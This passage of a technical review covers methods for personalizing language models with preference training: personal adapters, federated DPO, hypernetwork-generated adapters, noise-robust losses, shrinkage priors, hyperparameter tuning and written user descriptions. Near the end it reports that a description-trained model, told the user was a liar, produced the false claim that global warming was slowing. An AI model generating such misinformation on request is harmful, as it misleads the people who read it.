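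Bu and colleagues tested the method on five writing tasks from LaMP and LongLaMP, two public benchmarks built from people's own texts. For each task, they tested on the 100 users with the longest histories and used the remaining users' data to train the shared adapter. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures, from 0 to 100, how much of the word sequence in the person's actual text also appears in the output.

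| Task | Shared adapter | OPPU | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 20.4 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| Reviews | 12.2 | 13.4 | 14.6 |
| Topic writing | 10.7 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| News headlines | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| Paper titles | 45.6 | 45.4 | 46.1 |

On average, CoPE scores 5.7% higher than OPPU, or one point in absolute terms. That gain combines the effects of DPO and the new decoding rule. Both OPPU and CoPE help more with longer texts, where there is more room for personal style. For paper titles, OPPU scores slightly below the shared adapter, even though these users have the most data.

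ROUGE-L measures how closely a model's output matches what a person wrote, not whether they would like to read it. Someone might prefer a clearer abstract than their own, but a model that wrote one could score lower for it.

### Choosing more useful pairs

DPO learns little from a pair when the implicit reward already places the rejected answer far below the person's text. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise CoPE and related methods for choosing such easy pairs and for ignoring any outside measure of what the person wants. Their method, GAP-DPO, samples a pool of answers from the model and gives each one a utility score $q$, which can be the answer's similarity to the person's own text or a rating from an automated judge.

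Their derivation asks how much one DPO update on a pair would raise the expected utility. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and let $z$ be the current DPO margin, meaning $\beta$ times the difference between their log-ratios. The update then points in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(g^+ - g^-).$$

They estimate the direction that raises utility as $w^+q^+g^+ + w^-q^-g^-$. The weights $w$ correct for the fact that an earlier version of the model wrote the answers. The inner product of the two directions gives the expected improvement. If the gradients of different answers are nearly orthogonal and have about the same squared length $C$, it simplifies to

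$$\delta \approx C\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,(w^+q^+ - w^-q^-).$$

At the start of training, the weights are 1 and the margin is zero, so the best pair is simply the one with the largest gap in utility. Later, the margin matters too. A pair with a utility gap of 0.3 and a margin of 4 scores 0.005, ignoring the constants, while a pair with a gap of 0.1 and no margin scores 0.05. The second pair is about nine times as useful, because the model hasn't yet learned to rank it. (Jin and colleagues write that the factor $\sigma(-z)$ emphasizes confident preferences, but as defined it shrinks when the margin grows.)

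GAP-DPO generates a new pool of answers every epoch, so they come from a model close to the current one. Both answers in a pair come from a model, which removes CoPE's contrast between human and machine writing. Jin and colleagues report consistent improvements over standard DPO variants in style, preference alignment and quality on personalized writing benchmarks. If the utility score is also the test metric, some improvement is almost guaranteed, so judgements from the users themselves would be more informative.

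GAP-DPO works without personal adapters. In the usual setup, the system retrieves similar items from the person's history and puts them in the prompt. The same selection rule could supply pairs for a personal adapter, as long as $q$ reflects the individual.

### When a few answers make an adapter worse

The test users for CoPE had long histories. APLaud, the method of Li, Jin and colleagues, addresses people with only a few dozen examples by restricting what their adapters can do. It first trains one shared adapter on everybody's data and decomposes its correction as

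$$BA = U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are directions that the correction detects in the layer's input, and the columns of $U$ are the directions it adds to the output. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each connection. APLaud then fixes $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ and gives each person a small matrix $C_u$ and two vectors $a_u$ and $b_u$:

$$W_u = W_0 + s\,U(\Sigma + C_u)V^{\top} + a_u b_u^{\top}.$$

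If two connections have strengths of 3 and 1, a person whose $C_u$ has −1 and 2 on its diagonal gets strengths of 2 and 3. Entries off the diagonal connect an input direction to a different output direction. The last term adds one new direction per matrix, for habits that the shared directions can't represent. At rank 64, each person needs 12,288 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, compared with 524,288 for a separate adapter.

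Li, Jin and colleagues give each person their own adapter to predict that person's answers to survey questions. They train it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the person's own multiple-choice answers, without preference pairs or a DPO loss. Their data come from the 200 most responsive people in each of two surveys from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, Gender & Leadership and Trust in Science. In an ablation, they vary the fraction of each person's data used for training.

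| Share of each person's training answers | Gender & Leadership accuracy | Trust in Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 68.4% | 79.4% |
| 80% | 68.1% | 77.4% |
| 50% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| 10% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| Shared adapter only | 65.2% | 72.1% |

With a tenth of the data, the personal adapter does worse than the shared one on both surveys. The full training sets contain roughly 24 and 30 answers per person, so a tenth is two or three answers. On Gender & Leadership, the shortfall of 1.9 points is about 12 of some 620 test answers, so it could be due to chance. The three-point shortfall on Trust in Science is stronger evidence that the personal adapter does worse with this little data.

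Li, Jin and colleagues say that accuracy falls more noticeably below about 30% of the data and that the personal model quickly recovers above that level. This fits Gender & Leadership better than Trust in Science, where the adapter loses nearly all of its seven-point advantage once the data is cut by half. Fifteen answers were therefore enough to help on Gender & Leadership but made almost no difference on Trust in Science.

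Even the shared adapter has some information about each person, because the prompt contains a written profile based on demographic details and ten of the person's survey answers. The researchers removed those ten answers from the training and test data. The advantage in the table is what a personal adapter adds beyond that profile.

### A smaller adapter or a better starting point?

Large adapters showed no sign of overfitting on Trust in Science, even though people had only 30 answers each. OPPU's accuracy rose from 73.1% at rank 1 to 75.8% at rank 8 and 77.0% at rank 64, then stayed at 77.0% at rank 128. APLaud reached 78.5% with about the same number of personal parameters as OPPU at rank 1. Reusing directions learned from everyone's data seems to matter more than limiting the number of parameters.

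The comparison somewhat favours APLaud, because Li, Jin and colleagues tried a range of starting values for the strength of its extra term and reported the best result. Five runs on Gender & Leadership with Llama 2 give a better idea of the difference. A compressed version of APLaud averaged 67.9% (standard deviation 0.4 points), OPPU averaged 66.0% (standard deviation 0.9 points), and the shared adapter averaged 64.0%.

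The researchers also tested whether the shared directions work for people whose data wasn't used to learn them, by training the shared adapter on a separate fifth of the users. The compressed version's accuracy on Gender & Leadership was 68.6%, about the same as before, but on Trust in Science it fell from 79.7% to 76.4%. They describe performance as virtually unchanged, which is true only of the first result. Training on the smaller group may not have produced all the directions the other users needed.

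### Keeping the adapter on the person's device

A separate adapter can also stay with its owner. In federated learning, several clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, combine this with DPO. One round works as follows:

1. The server sends the shared model to the clients.
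2. Each client adds its private adapter and takes three DPO steps on its own preference pairs, updating both the model and the adapter.
3. Each client uploads the change in the shared model and keeps its adapter.
4. The server averages the uploaded changes.

The adapters are meant to absorb preferences that differ between clients, so that updates to the shared model conflict less. Jiang and Sarkar prove a convergence bound that replaces the original measure of disagreement with a smaller one and adds a penalty for adapters that haven't finished training. The new measure is guaranteed to be smaller only under extra conditions, such as adapters that change similar directions in the weights. An adapter on the attention matrices can't absorb disagreements about weights elsewhere in the model.

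The experiments used DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, and five clients with 120 preference pairs each. Training ran for 80 rounds of three steps, with four pairs per step, or about eight passes through each client's data. On SHP, a dataset of comments ranked by Reddit votes, accuracy was about 80% with private adapters and 82% with one fully shared model. On Anthropic's hh-rlhf dialogues, it was about 95% with private adapters and 92% with the shared model, although a separate plot of individual clients shows an average of only 90% to 92% with adapters.

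Jiang and Sarkar calculated this accuracy on the clients' training pairs. A model can score highly on 120 pairs by memorising them, so the results show that the training procedure runs, but not that the adapters predict anyone's future choices. They also divided the pairs among the clients at random, according to the limitations section, although the main text describes the clients' preferences as different. The clients therefore had no systematic differences in taste for the adapters to learn, so it is unsurprising that the shared model did slightly better on SHP.

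The same problem limits what we can learn from the rank ablation. On SHP, ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16 gave accuracies between 78% and 82%, with rank 4 highest and rank 16 lowest. On hh-rlhf, all four gave 90% to 92%. Each setting ran with only one random seed. The gradient norm, which measures how close training is to settling, was lowest at rank 8 on SHP but kept falling up to rank 16 on hh-rlhf. These results show no sign of a best rank that would carry over to other data.

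A client could keep a soft prompt private just as well as an adapter, so privacy alone is not a reason to choose an adapter over an embedding. Jiang and Sarkar acknowledge that even when the adapter stays private, the uploaded changes to the full model can leak information about a client's data.

### Generating an adapter from a profile

OPPU and APLaud need a training run for each person. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Profile-to-PEFT, which replaces that run with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network.

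For each request, a text profile combines the base model's summary of the person's history with two relevant past items. A frozen embedding model turns the profile into a vector. The hypernetwork combines this vector with learned codes for a layer and a weight matrix, then outputs the two thin matrices of a rank-8 adapter for that weight matrix. During training, the adapter is added to the language model, and a supervised loss measures how well the model predicts what the person wrote next. The gradient passes through the adapter to update the hypernetwork. DPO could replace the supervised loss if each training user had preference pairs.

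Tan and colleagues report that this makes deployment 33 times faster than with OPPU. They tested both methods on seven LaMP and three LongLaMP tasks, usually with 200 test users per task who were not in the hypernetwork's training data.

| Method | Classification accuracy | Writing, ROUGE-L | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 52.2% | 21.4 | 31 ms |
| Full history in the prompt | 57.5% | 22.4 | 462 ms |
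| OPPU | 56.8% | 22.1 | 36 ms |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 58.0% | 24.4 | 40 ms |

Profile-to-PEFT has the best averages, but it beats OPPU on only five of the ten tasks. Its entire lead in writing comes from paraphrasing tweets, where it scores 43.7 against OPPU's 30.5. The two methods tie on average over the other five writing tasks. The tweet score is also odd because ROUGE-L nearly equals ROUGE-1, which measures shared words regardless of order. For every other method on this task, ROUGE-L is about 14% lower than ROUGE-1.

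Generated adapters matched OPPU without any training for the new person, which is useful even though the results don't show that they are better than trained ones. The variety of people in the training data mattered more than their number. When Tan and colleagues trained on 50 clusters of similar users instead of 10, the classification score (F1) for unusual test users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Using all of the training users instead of 20% of them made little difference.

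A generated adapter has millions of parameters, but they are all computed from one profile vector, so the adapter can't contain any information about the person that the vector leaves out. In this respect, Profile-to-PEFT is closer to an embedding method than to OPPU. The adapter gives it a more flexible way to apply the embedding.

### Adapter or embedding?

The fairest test would train both an embedding and an adapter for the same people on the same preference pairs. Dong and colleagues came closest with their reward-model experiments, where a shared model with embeddings did better overall, but a separate model did better for a simulated user who usually disagreed with the majority.

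This suggests that an adapter is worth training for someone who has both plenty of data and preferences that the shared model can't express. Plenty of data isn't enough by itself, because with hundreds of pairs per annotator, P-DPO's embeddings already predicted choices so well that adapters would have had little left to improve. For someone with only a handful of labels, the APLaud ablation suggests using the shared model, and methods such as NP-DPO can compute an embedding for that person without fitting any new weights.

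The evidence for adapters is also stronger for imitating people than for satisfying them. OPPU and APLaud learn from texts and survey answers, and CoPE's rejected outputs are synthetic. The federated experiment used real preference pairs, but its clients did not have distinct preferences. No one has yet shown that a personal adapter trained with DPO on one person's real choices beats an embedding trained on the same choices.

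A developer can check this for each person by holding out some of their labels and comparing how well the two models predict them. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 10 points with 20 held-out pairs and about 3 points with 200, so the check can reliably show that someone needs their own adapter only if they have hundreds of labels.

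## How can training avoid fitting one person's noisy labels?

A person who has labelled only a few pairs provides too little data to fit a model or to check it. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, everyone mistakenly picks the answer they like less 10% of the time, and Ana picks B. She may prefer B (0.1 × 0.9), or she may prefer A and have made a mistake (0.9 × 0.1). These are equally probable, so we can't tell from her label which is true. If she sees the pair again and picks B a second time, the probability that she prefers B rises from 50% to 90%, provided her mistakes are independent, but few preference datasets contain such repeats.

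### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains a small set of repeated judgments. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer drew on stored facts about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength of the first preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate | Implied slip rate |
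|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 29% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 15% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 20% |

The last column assumes that each person has a fixed preference and picks against it with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. If someone judges the same pair twice, their two choices match with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which is 68% when $\varepsilon$ is 20%. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study of app screens changed only 7.3% of their choices, but they could see their earlier choices.

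The 20% slip rate is a rough estimate. If one person's judgments have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the 95% interval for the matching rate runs from about 52% to 84%, which corresponds to slip rates between 40% and 9%. The difference between slight and strong preferences could also be due to chance. Some mismatches may not be mistakes, because people can change their minds in three days.

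The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which participants had preferred one answer. This is reasonable for a model of people in general, but it would leave only three or four labels for a person who gave eight.

### Why unanimous labels have no best fit

Suppose Ben has compared a long answer with a short one four times and picked the short one each time. If the model gives all four pairs the same implicit reward gap $s$, his part of the DPO loss is

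$$4 \log\big(1 + e^{-s}\big).$$

The loss is 0.19 at a gap of 3, 0.03 at a gap of 5 and 0.0002 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum, so the gap widens for as long as training continues. If Ben had picked the long answer once, that one label would have limited the best-fitting gap to a moderate $\log 3 \approx 1.1$.

Four matching labels are weak evidence of a strong preference. A person with no preference gives four matching labels one time in eight, and a person who picks the short answer 80% of the time picks it in all four comparisons 41% of the time. Li and colleagues showed that the same infinite reward gap, which no KL penalty can outweigh, leads P-DPO to produce empty summaries, but their simulated workers did have an absolute preference.

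### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the infinite target with a finite one. They start from an objective that uses preference probabilities directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ from a fixed comparison distribution, and $\Psi$ is any increasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, then under the Bradley–Terry model it equals the reward difference $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, and the objective is the usual RLHF objective plus a constant. This $\Psi$ grows without bound as the preference probability $p$ approaches 1. In identity preference optimization (IPO), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use $\Psi(p) = p$ instead, which is at most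 1.

To see where IPO's target comes from, suppose there are two answers, the short one always wins, and the comparison distribution contains both equally often. The short answer then beats a randomly drawn answer 75% of the time, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, and the long answer does so 25% of the time. These probabilities replace the rewards in the closed-form solution, so the optimal gap between the two log-ratios is $(0.75 - 0.25)/\beta = 1/(2\beta)$. The IPO loss is the squared difference between the model's gap and this target.

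For a personalized version, let $h_\theta(e)$ be the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, as in FSPO's loss, but with the embedding $e$ before the prompt. With P-DPO's two terms, one for the person and one for the generic embedding, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-IPO}} = \alpha\left(h_\theta(e_u) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + (1-\alpha)\left(h_\theta(e_0) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Li and colleagues propose this loss in an appendix, but their formula divides one log-probability by another where it should take the logarithm of a ratio. The difference matters. Suppose the reference policy gives both answers a log-probability of −100, and $\beta = 0.5$. The printed formula is at its minimum when the preferred answer's log-probability is twice the other's, for example −200 against −100, which makes the preferred answer far less likely. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback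 on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) prints IPO with differences of log-ratios, as above. (It also multiplies the expression inside the square by $\beta$, which rescales the loss without moving its minimum.)

When a share $p$ of the labels favours one answer, the best gap is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The gap reaches the full target of $1/(2\beta)$ when all four of four labels favour that answer, half the target when three do, and zero when the labels split evenly. The survey reports that DPO overfitted in a synthetic experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, while IPO did not.

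IPO limits the gap, but its target is the same whether four out of four labels favor an answer or forty out of forty do. The limit can also be too loose to matter. At $\beta = 0.5$, the target gap is 1, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by about 2.7. At FSPO's $\beta$ of 0.005, the target gap is 100 and the factor is $e^{100}$.

### Label smoothing and noise correction

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong:

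$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(s) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-s).$$

The second term grows as the gap widens, so the best-fitting gap is now finite even when all the labels agree, and it satisfies $\sigma(s) = 1-\varepsilon$. With a slip rate of 20%, the best fit to Ben's labels when they all agree is a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. If three of his four labels agree, the best-fitting probability is 65%.

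A noise-corrected loss has a different aim, which is to recover the preference behind the slips. If the slip rate is 20% and someone picks the short answer 75% of the time, their underlying preference must be stronger than 75%, because slips pull the observed share towards one half. The correction combines the ordinary loss $\ell(s) = -\log\sigma(s)$ on the recorded label with the loss on the reversed label:

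$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(s) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-s)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over random labeling errors, this loss equals the loss on error-free labels. If a person picks one response three times out of four, the best-fitting probability for that response is $(0.75 - 0.2)/0.6 \approx 92\%$, well above what ordinary DPO gives.

That average is reliable when many labels share the same parameters, but it doesn't protect a person with only four labels. If those labels are unanimous, the subtracted term grows with the gap, so the loss falls towards minus infinity. Under ordinary DPO, the push towards a wider gap fades as the gap grows, but under the corrected loss with a 20% slip rate, it never drops below a third per label. Noise correction therefore suits the shared weights, but a personal embedding needs a method that limits the influence of a few labels.

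Both losses also depend on knowing the slip rate. Using a single value for everyone treats careful people's real preferences as mistakes, and estimating a value for each person requires repeated labels, which most datasets lack.

### Shrinking a person towards the population

The standard statistical remedy is shrinkage, which starts each estimate at the population average and moves it only as far as the person's data justifies. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds that Ben picks the short answer. Suppose the population as a whole is indifferent, and individuals' log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This puts about two thirds of people between 27% and 73%. After $k$ short choices out of $n$, the most probable $\theta$ maximises

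$$k\log\sigma(\theta) + (n-k)\log\sigma(-\theta) - \tfrac12\theta^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k - n\,\sigma(\theta) = \theta$. When $k = n = 4$, the solution is $\theta \approx 1.04$, which corresponds to a probability of 74%. The table compares this result with those from the other losses at a slip rate of 20%.

| Method | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 40 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 75% | Rises towards 100% | Rises towards 100% |
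| Label smoothing | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Noise correction | 92% | Rises towards 100% | Rises towards 100% |
| Gaussian prior | 62% | 74% | 93% |

The prior makes the estimate depend on whether a person made four unanimous choices or forty. Without it, both would push the estimate toward 100%, because the fitted gap grows without limit. The prior also reduces the effect of one changed label. If one of the four choices is reversed, the estimate falls from 74% to 62%, rather than from nearly 100% to 75%.

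The prior's centre and variance both affect how much a few choices change the prediction. If 70% of the population's choices favour long answers, the prior is centred at log-odds of −0.85 for short ones. One short choice then raises Ben's predicted probability of picking short from 30% to 43%, a second raises it to about 52%, and four raise it to 64%. Someone who picks the long answer four times gets a prediction of 82% for long. Predictions are therefore less accurate at first for people with unusual tastes. If the population's choices were evenly split and the variance were 4, Ben's four short choices would raise his probability to 88%. A developer can estimate the right variance from how much earlier users differed.

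In training code, the prior is a penalty on the squared length of each person's offset, and the code has to add it only once per person. If the code adds the full penalty for every pair, the penalty grows as fast as the evidence from the labels, and the fitted probability stays at 60% whether the person made the same choice once, four times or forty times.

A moderate prediction also doesn't guarantee moderate text, because a low $\beta$ magnifies it in the output, just as it magnified the 70% vote.

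### What the existing designs restrict

P-DPO's embedding is a shared vector plus a personal offset. The shared vector serves as the centre of such a prior, since an offset of zero gives the generic embedding, but nothing serves as the variance, because the loss doesn't penalize larger offsets. Short training has a partly similar effect to a penalty if offsets start at zero, because a person with four pairs gets far fewer updates than a person with forty. If a penalty is added, the shared adapter can learn to respond more strongly to short offsets, which undoes the penalty. The adapter is frozen when a newcomer's embedding is trained, so it can't adjust in this way.

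A small set of prototypes limits the directions in which a person's estimated preferences can differ from other people's. If the prototype weights can be any real numbers, as in P-DPO, four unanimous labels can still push the estimate arbitrarily far in one of those directions. PAL's weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the estimate can't go past the most extreme prototype, but four labels can move it all the way there, just as forty can. Low rank also leaves distance unrestricted, because it limits the form of a change to the model's weights and not its size. APLaud's personal adapters reuse shared directions, but they still did worse than the shared adapter when people had only two or three training answers.

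PPD's embedding dropout and P-DPO's generic term train the model to work without a personal embedding, but neither reduces the effect of a noisy embedding when one is present.

An encoder such as NP-DPO's can learn from its training users how much to shrink a user's estimated preferences, provided that its encoding reflects the number of context pairs. If those training users rarely mislabel pairs, the encoder will rely too heavily on a real person's few labels.

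### Tuning with a few validation pairs

Developers often limit overfitting by stopping training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, show that this method can select a worse DPO model. They trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback for several epochs, and a language model compared each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's. The win rate rose over the first few epochs and then fell. The checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses correlated with higher win rates. The runs used a single random seed.

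An alternative method, PEPO, splits the data into subsets and trains a separate adapter on each. For each possible next token, it takes the lowest probability that any adapter gives, then rescales these values so they sum to one. Suppose one adapter gives a word 60% and another gives it 10%, while both give a second word 30%. The second word ends up more likely because the adapters agree on it. On Llama, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimization. Too many subsets made the results worse because each adapter had less data, so PEPO is a poor fit for one person's small set of labels. Splitting Ben's four choices in half also gives two adapters that agree completely, since the choices in both halves are unanimous.

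Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether validation loss is a reliable guide for choosing the learning rate and $\beta$ in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and scored every configuration on eleven benchmarks. They measured regret, which is 0 for the best configuration and 1 for the worst. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others. A random choice would average 0.5 if scores were spread evenly.

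At 4 billion parameters, the best configuration would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst configurations did worse than the model before DPO. Validation loss is an unreliable way to choose a configuration, partly because the DPO loss contains $\beta$, so losses at different values of $\beta$ aren't directly comparable. Even with $\beta$ fixed, the rank correlation between validation loss and overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67.

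The best settings also changed with the data. Mahadik and colleagues took the best of nine configurations on the Dolci-Instruct-DPO dataset and applied it to UltraFeedback.

| Model size | Regret after changing the dataset |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting for one dataset was the worst for the other. The experiments covered only one pair of datasets and one family of models, with one run per configuration, so they can't show how often such reversals happen. But they do show that copying $\beta$ and the learning rate from a published recipe is risky.

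Neither study trained personal models, but their results suggest tuning the training settings for each person, because each person's labels are a small dataset with its own slip rate and strength of taste. However, five held-out pairs are too few to tune on. Suppose one setting predicts 70% of a person's choices, another predicts 60%, and their errors are independent. On five pairs, the better setting scores higher only 50% of the time. The two tie 25% of the time, and the worse one scores higher the other 25%.

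A practical approach is to choose one value of each setting for everyone, using held-out pairs pooled across people. Five pairs from each of 1,000 people make 5,000 pairs, which reduces the standard error of an accuracy of 70% to about 0.7 points. If those people are absent from the training data, the test also measures the accuracy a newcomer would get. This method works for the strength of the penalty on the offset, the number of steps for fitting a newcomer and $\beta$. Because the penalty's effect depends on the number of labels, one shared strength still constrains the offset more for a person with four labels than for a person with forty.

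Pooling reduces noise in the validation score, but the score is still a poor guide to the text a model generates, so developers also need to compare generated answers. They can do this with less compute by comparing configurations partway through training. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of configurations after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking. Pooled results can still hide that a setting works badly for people with unusual tastes if it works well for the majority, so it helps to score the results for those people separately.

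### When the model ignores the person

Too much shrinkage causes the opposite failure, in which everyone gets the same representation. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this in VPL, the method that encodes a person's preference pairs as a vector. VPL trains a reward model, not a policy. Its encoder turns a person's pairs $D_u$ into a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and the reward model receives a sample $z$ from that distribution. The loss is

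$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

The KL term here, which does not involve the reference policy, equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2 + v - 1 - \log v)$ for each dimension of $z$. It is zero only when the mean $\mu$ is 0 and the variance $v$ is 1. Anything the encoder records about a person therefore adds to the loss, so recording it helps only if it improves predictions enough to offset that increase.

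Early in training, the encoder's output is too noisy to help much, and the reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and answers alone, so it learns to ignore $z$. The encoder can then reduce the KL term to zero by outputting a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every user. This is called posterior collapse, and it leaves a single reward for the whole population.

Kim and Kim detected collapse by reversing all of a person's labels to create a fictitious user. On a simple dataset, in a model that had not collapsed, this reversed the sign of the user's mean and left the variance unchanged. In a collapsed model, neither the mean nor the variance changed.

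Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), turns this observation into a training signal. It has three parts:

- A guidance loss, $\tfrac12\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big)$, which is 0 when the two means point in opposite directions and 1 when they are identical. A similar term keeps the variances the same.
- A transformation that gives $z$ a more flexible distribution than a normal one. It splits the encoder's remaining output $c$ into $\tfrac12(c - c_{\text{swap}})$, which changes sign when the labels do, and $\tfrac12(c + c_{\text{swap}})$, which doesn't. The first half shifts $z$ and the second scales it.
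- A reward model that adjusts how strongly $z$ affects each prediction, depending on how clear the person's preferences are.

The split in the second part is useful beyond this method. Reversing someone's labels doesn't change the subjects of their prompts, so the half that changes sign should contain their taste and not the subject matter. PPD's embedding may mix the two.

Kim and Kim tested SPL on simulated users whose choices follow GPT-4's scores for two or four qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness and honesty. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs. A dimension is active if its mean varies noticeably between users.

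| Simulated users | One reward for all | VPL | SPL | VPL's active dimensions | SPL's active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| Four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed on both this model and a smaller one at all three values of $\gamma$ that Kim and Kim tried. SPL never collapsed, and it took 1% to 2% more processor time. Its gain of about five points is substantial for a population on which VPL learned nothing about individual preferences.

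In the row for two types, 91% of VPL's dimensions varied between users, but its accuracy was the same as with a single reward. A measure of collapse that only counts varying dimensions can therefore miss that the encoder's vectors don't improve accuracy. SPL gained only one point, so either the remaining differences between the two types are hard to predict or its vectors also miss most of them.

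Kim and Kim did not test a DPO-trained policy. P-DPO and NP-DPO have no KL term on the user representation, so their losses don't penalize storing information about a person there. But a model can still learn to ignore a noisy embedding if its shared weights already predict most choices. Premier's image adapters, for example, produced similar pictures for everyone until training included a loss that separated users' representations.

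The swap test works for any policy that reads context pairs. A developer can reverse the labels in the context and check whether the implicit reward's ranking changes on pairs where people disagree. The ranking should not change on pairs where one answer is wrong, because the fictitious user implied by the reversed labels, who would prefer the wrong answer, does not resemble a real person.

SPL's guidance loss could also be added to an encoder trained with DPO, but noisy labels would require care. The cosine depends only on direction, so the loss is as low for two short opposite vectors as for two long ones. Even someone who clicks at random gets a vector with a direction, and only the KL term or a similar penalty keeps that vector short.

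## How do learned representations compare with written descriptions, and how is that tested?

Nobody can read a learned vector, so a developer has to run something like the swap test to find out whether it affects a model's answers. The alternative is to describe the person in words, such as "likes short answers and dislikes jokes", and add the description to the prompt of a model that follows instructions well. Ana can read and correct such a description, and it still works when the developer switches to another model. P-DPO learns its vectors together with one model's adapter, so they don't work with any other model.

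People often struggle to describe what they like, which is why Dang and colleagues trained PPD on choices between pictures. Written descriptions are also imprecise about degree. When asked for a short answer, one model might write 50 words and another 150, whereas training can adjust a vector until the answers are the length Ana picks.

### Training a model to follow descriptions

Ordinary DPO doesn't train a model to follow a description of the user, because its preference pairs don't include one. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user has said they are sober and a DPO-trained model suggests hiring a bartender. They added user descriptions to existing preference datasets and trained a model on the result.

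Given a preference pair, the large language model Llama 3.1 405B writes one sentence describing a person who would prefer the chosen answer and another describing a person who would prefer the rejected one. In one pair, the question is whether brownies would be okay for a school cake drive. The chosen answer simply says yes, so the model describes a person who values simplicity. Because the rejected answer mentions packaging, the second description is of a practical person who wants logistical details. When GPT-4o was given one of these descriptions and both answers, it picked the answer the description was written to match 91% of the time.

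Balepur and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, using the descriptions that went with the chosen answers. They compared it with a model that had DPO training without descriptions, and gave both models the same description at test time. A judge model, Prometheus, decided which response suited the description better. With descriptions written for chosen answers, the new model won 40% of comparisons and lost 32%. With descriptions written for rejected answers, it won 46% and lost 27%. Ordinary DPO already caters to popular tastes, so it makes sense that the gap is wider for less common ones. (A revised version of *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) raises the overall result from 43% against 29% to 46% against 27%.)

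Ten computer science students also wrote their own descriptions for twelve questions and rated both models' answers. They found the new model's answers clearly more personal and about equally good at answering the question. This pilot is small, but the raters had written the descriptions themselves.

The training does not help a system infer a description of someone from their past choices. It also makes the model follow descriptions that it should ignore. For example, when the user was described as a liar who wanted to mislead others, the model generated the claim that global warming had been slowing down.

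### POPI: training the summary as well

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second language model to write a description of a person from their history. It uses the personalized DPO loss with this description in place of P-DPO's vector.

The summary writer is trained with reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words as they can through a vector. For each person, it writes eight summaries. The answering model, which stays frozen at this stage, computes the DPO loss on one of the person's pairs with each summary in its prompt. Training makes summaries more likely when their loss is lower than the rest of the group's. An optional second stage fine-tunes the answering model on the finished summaries.

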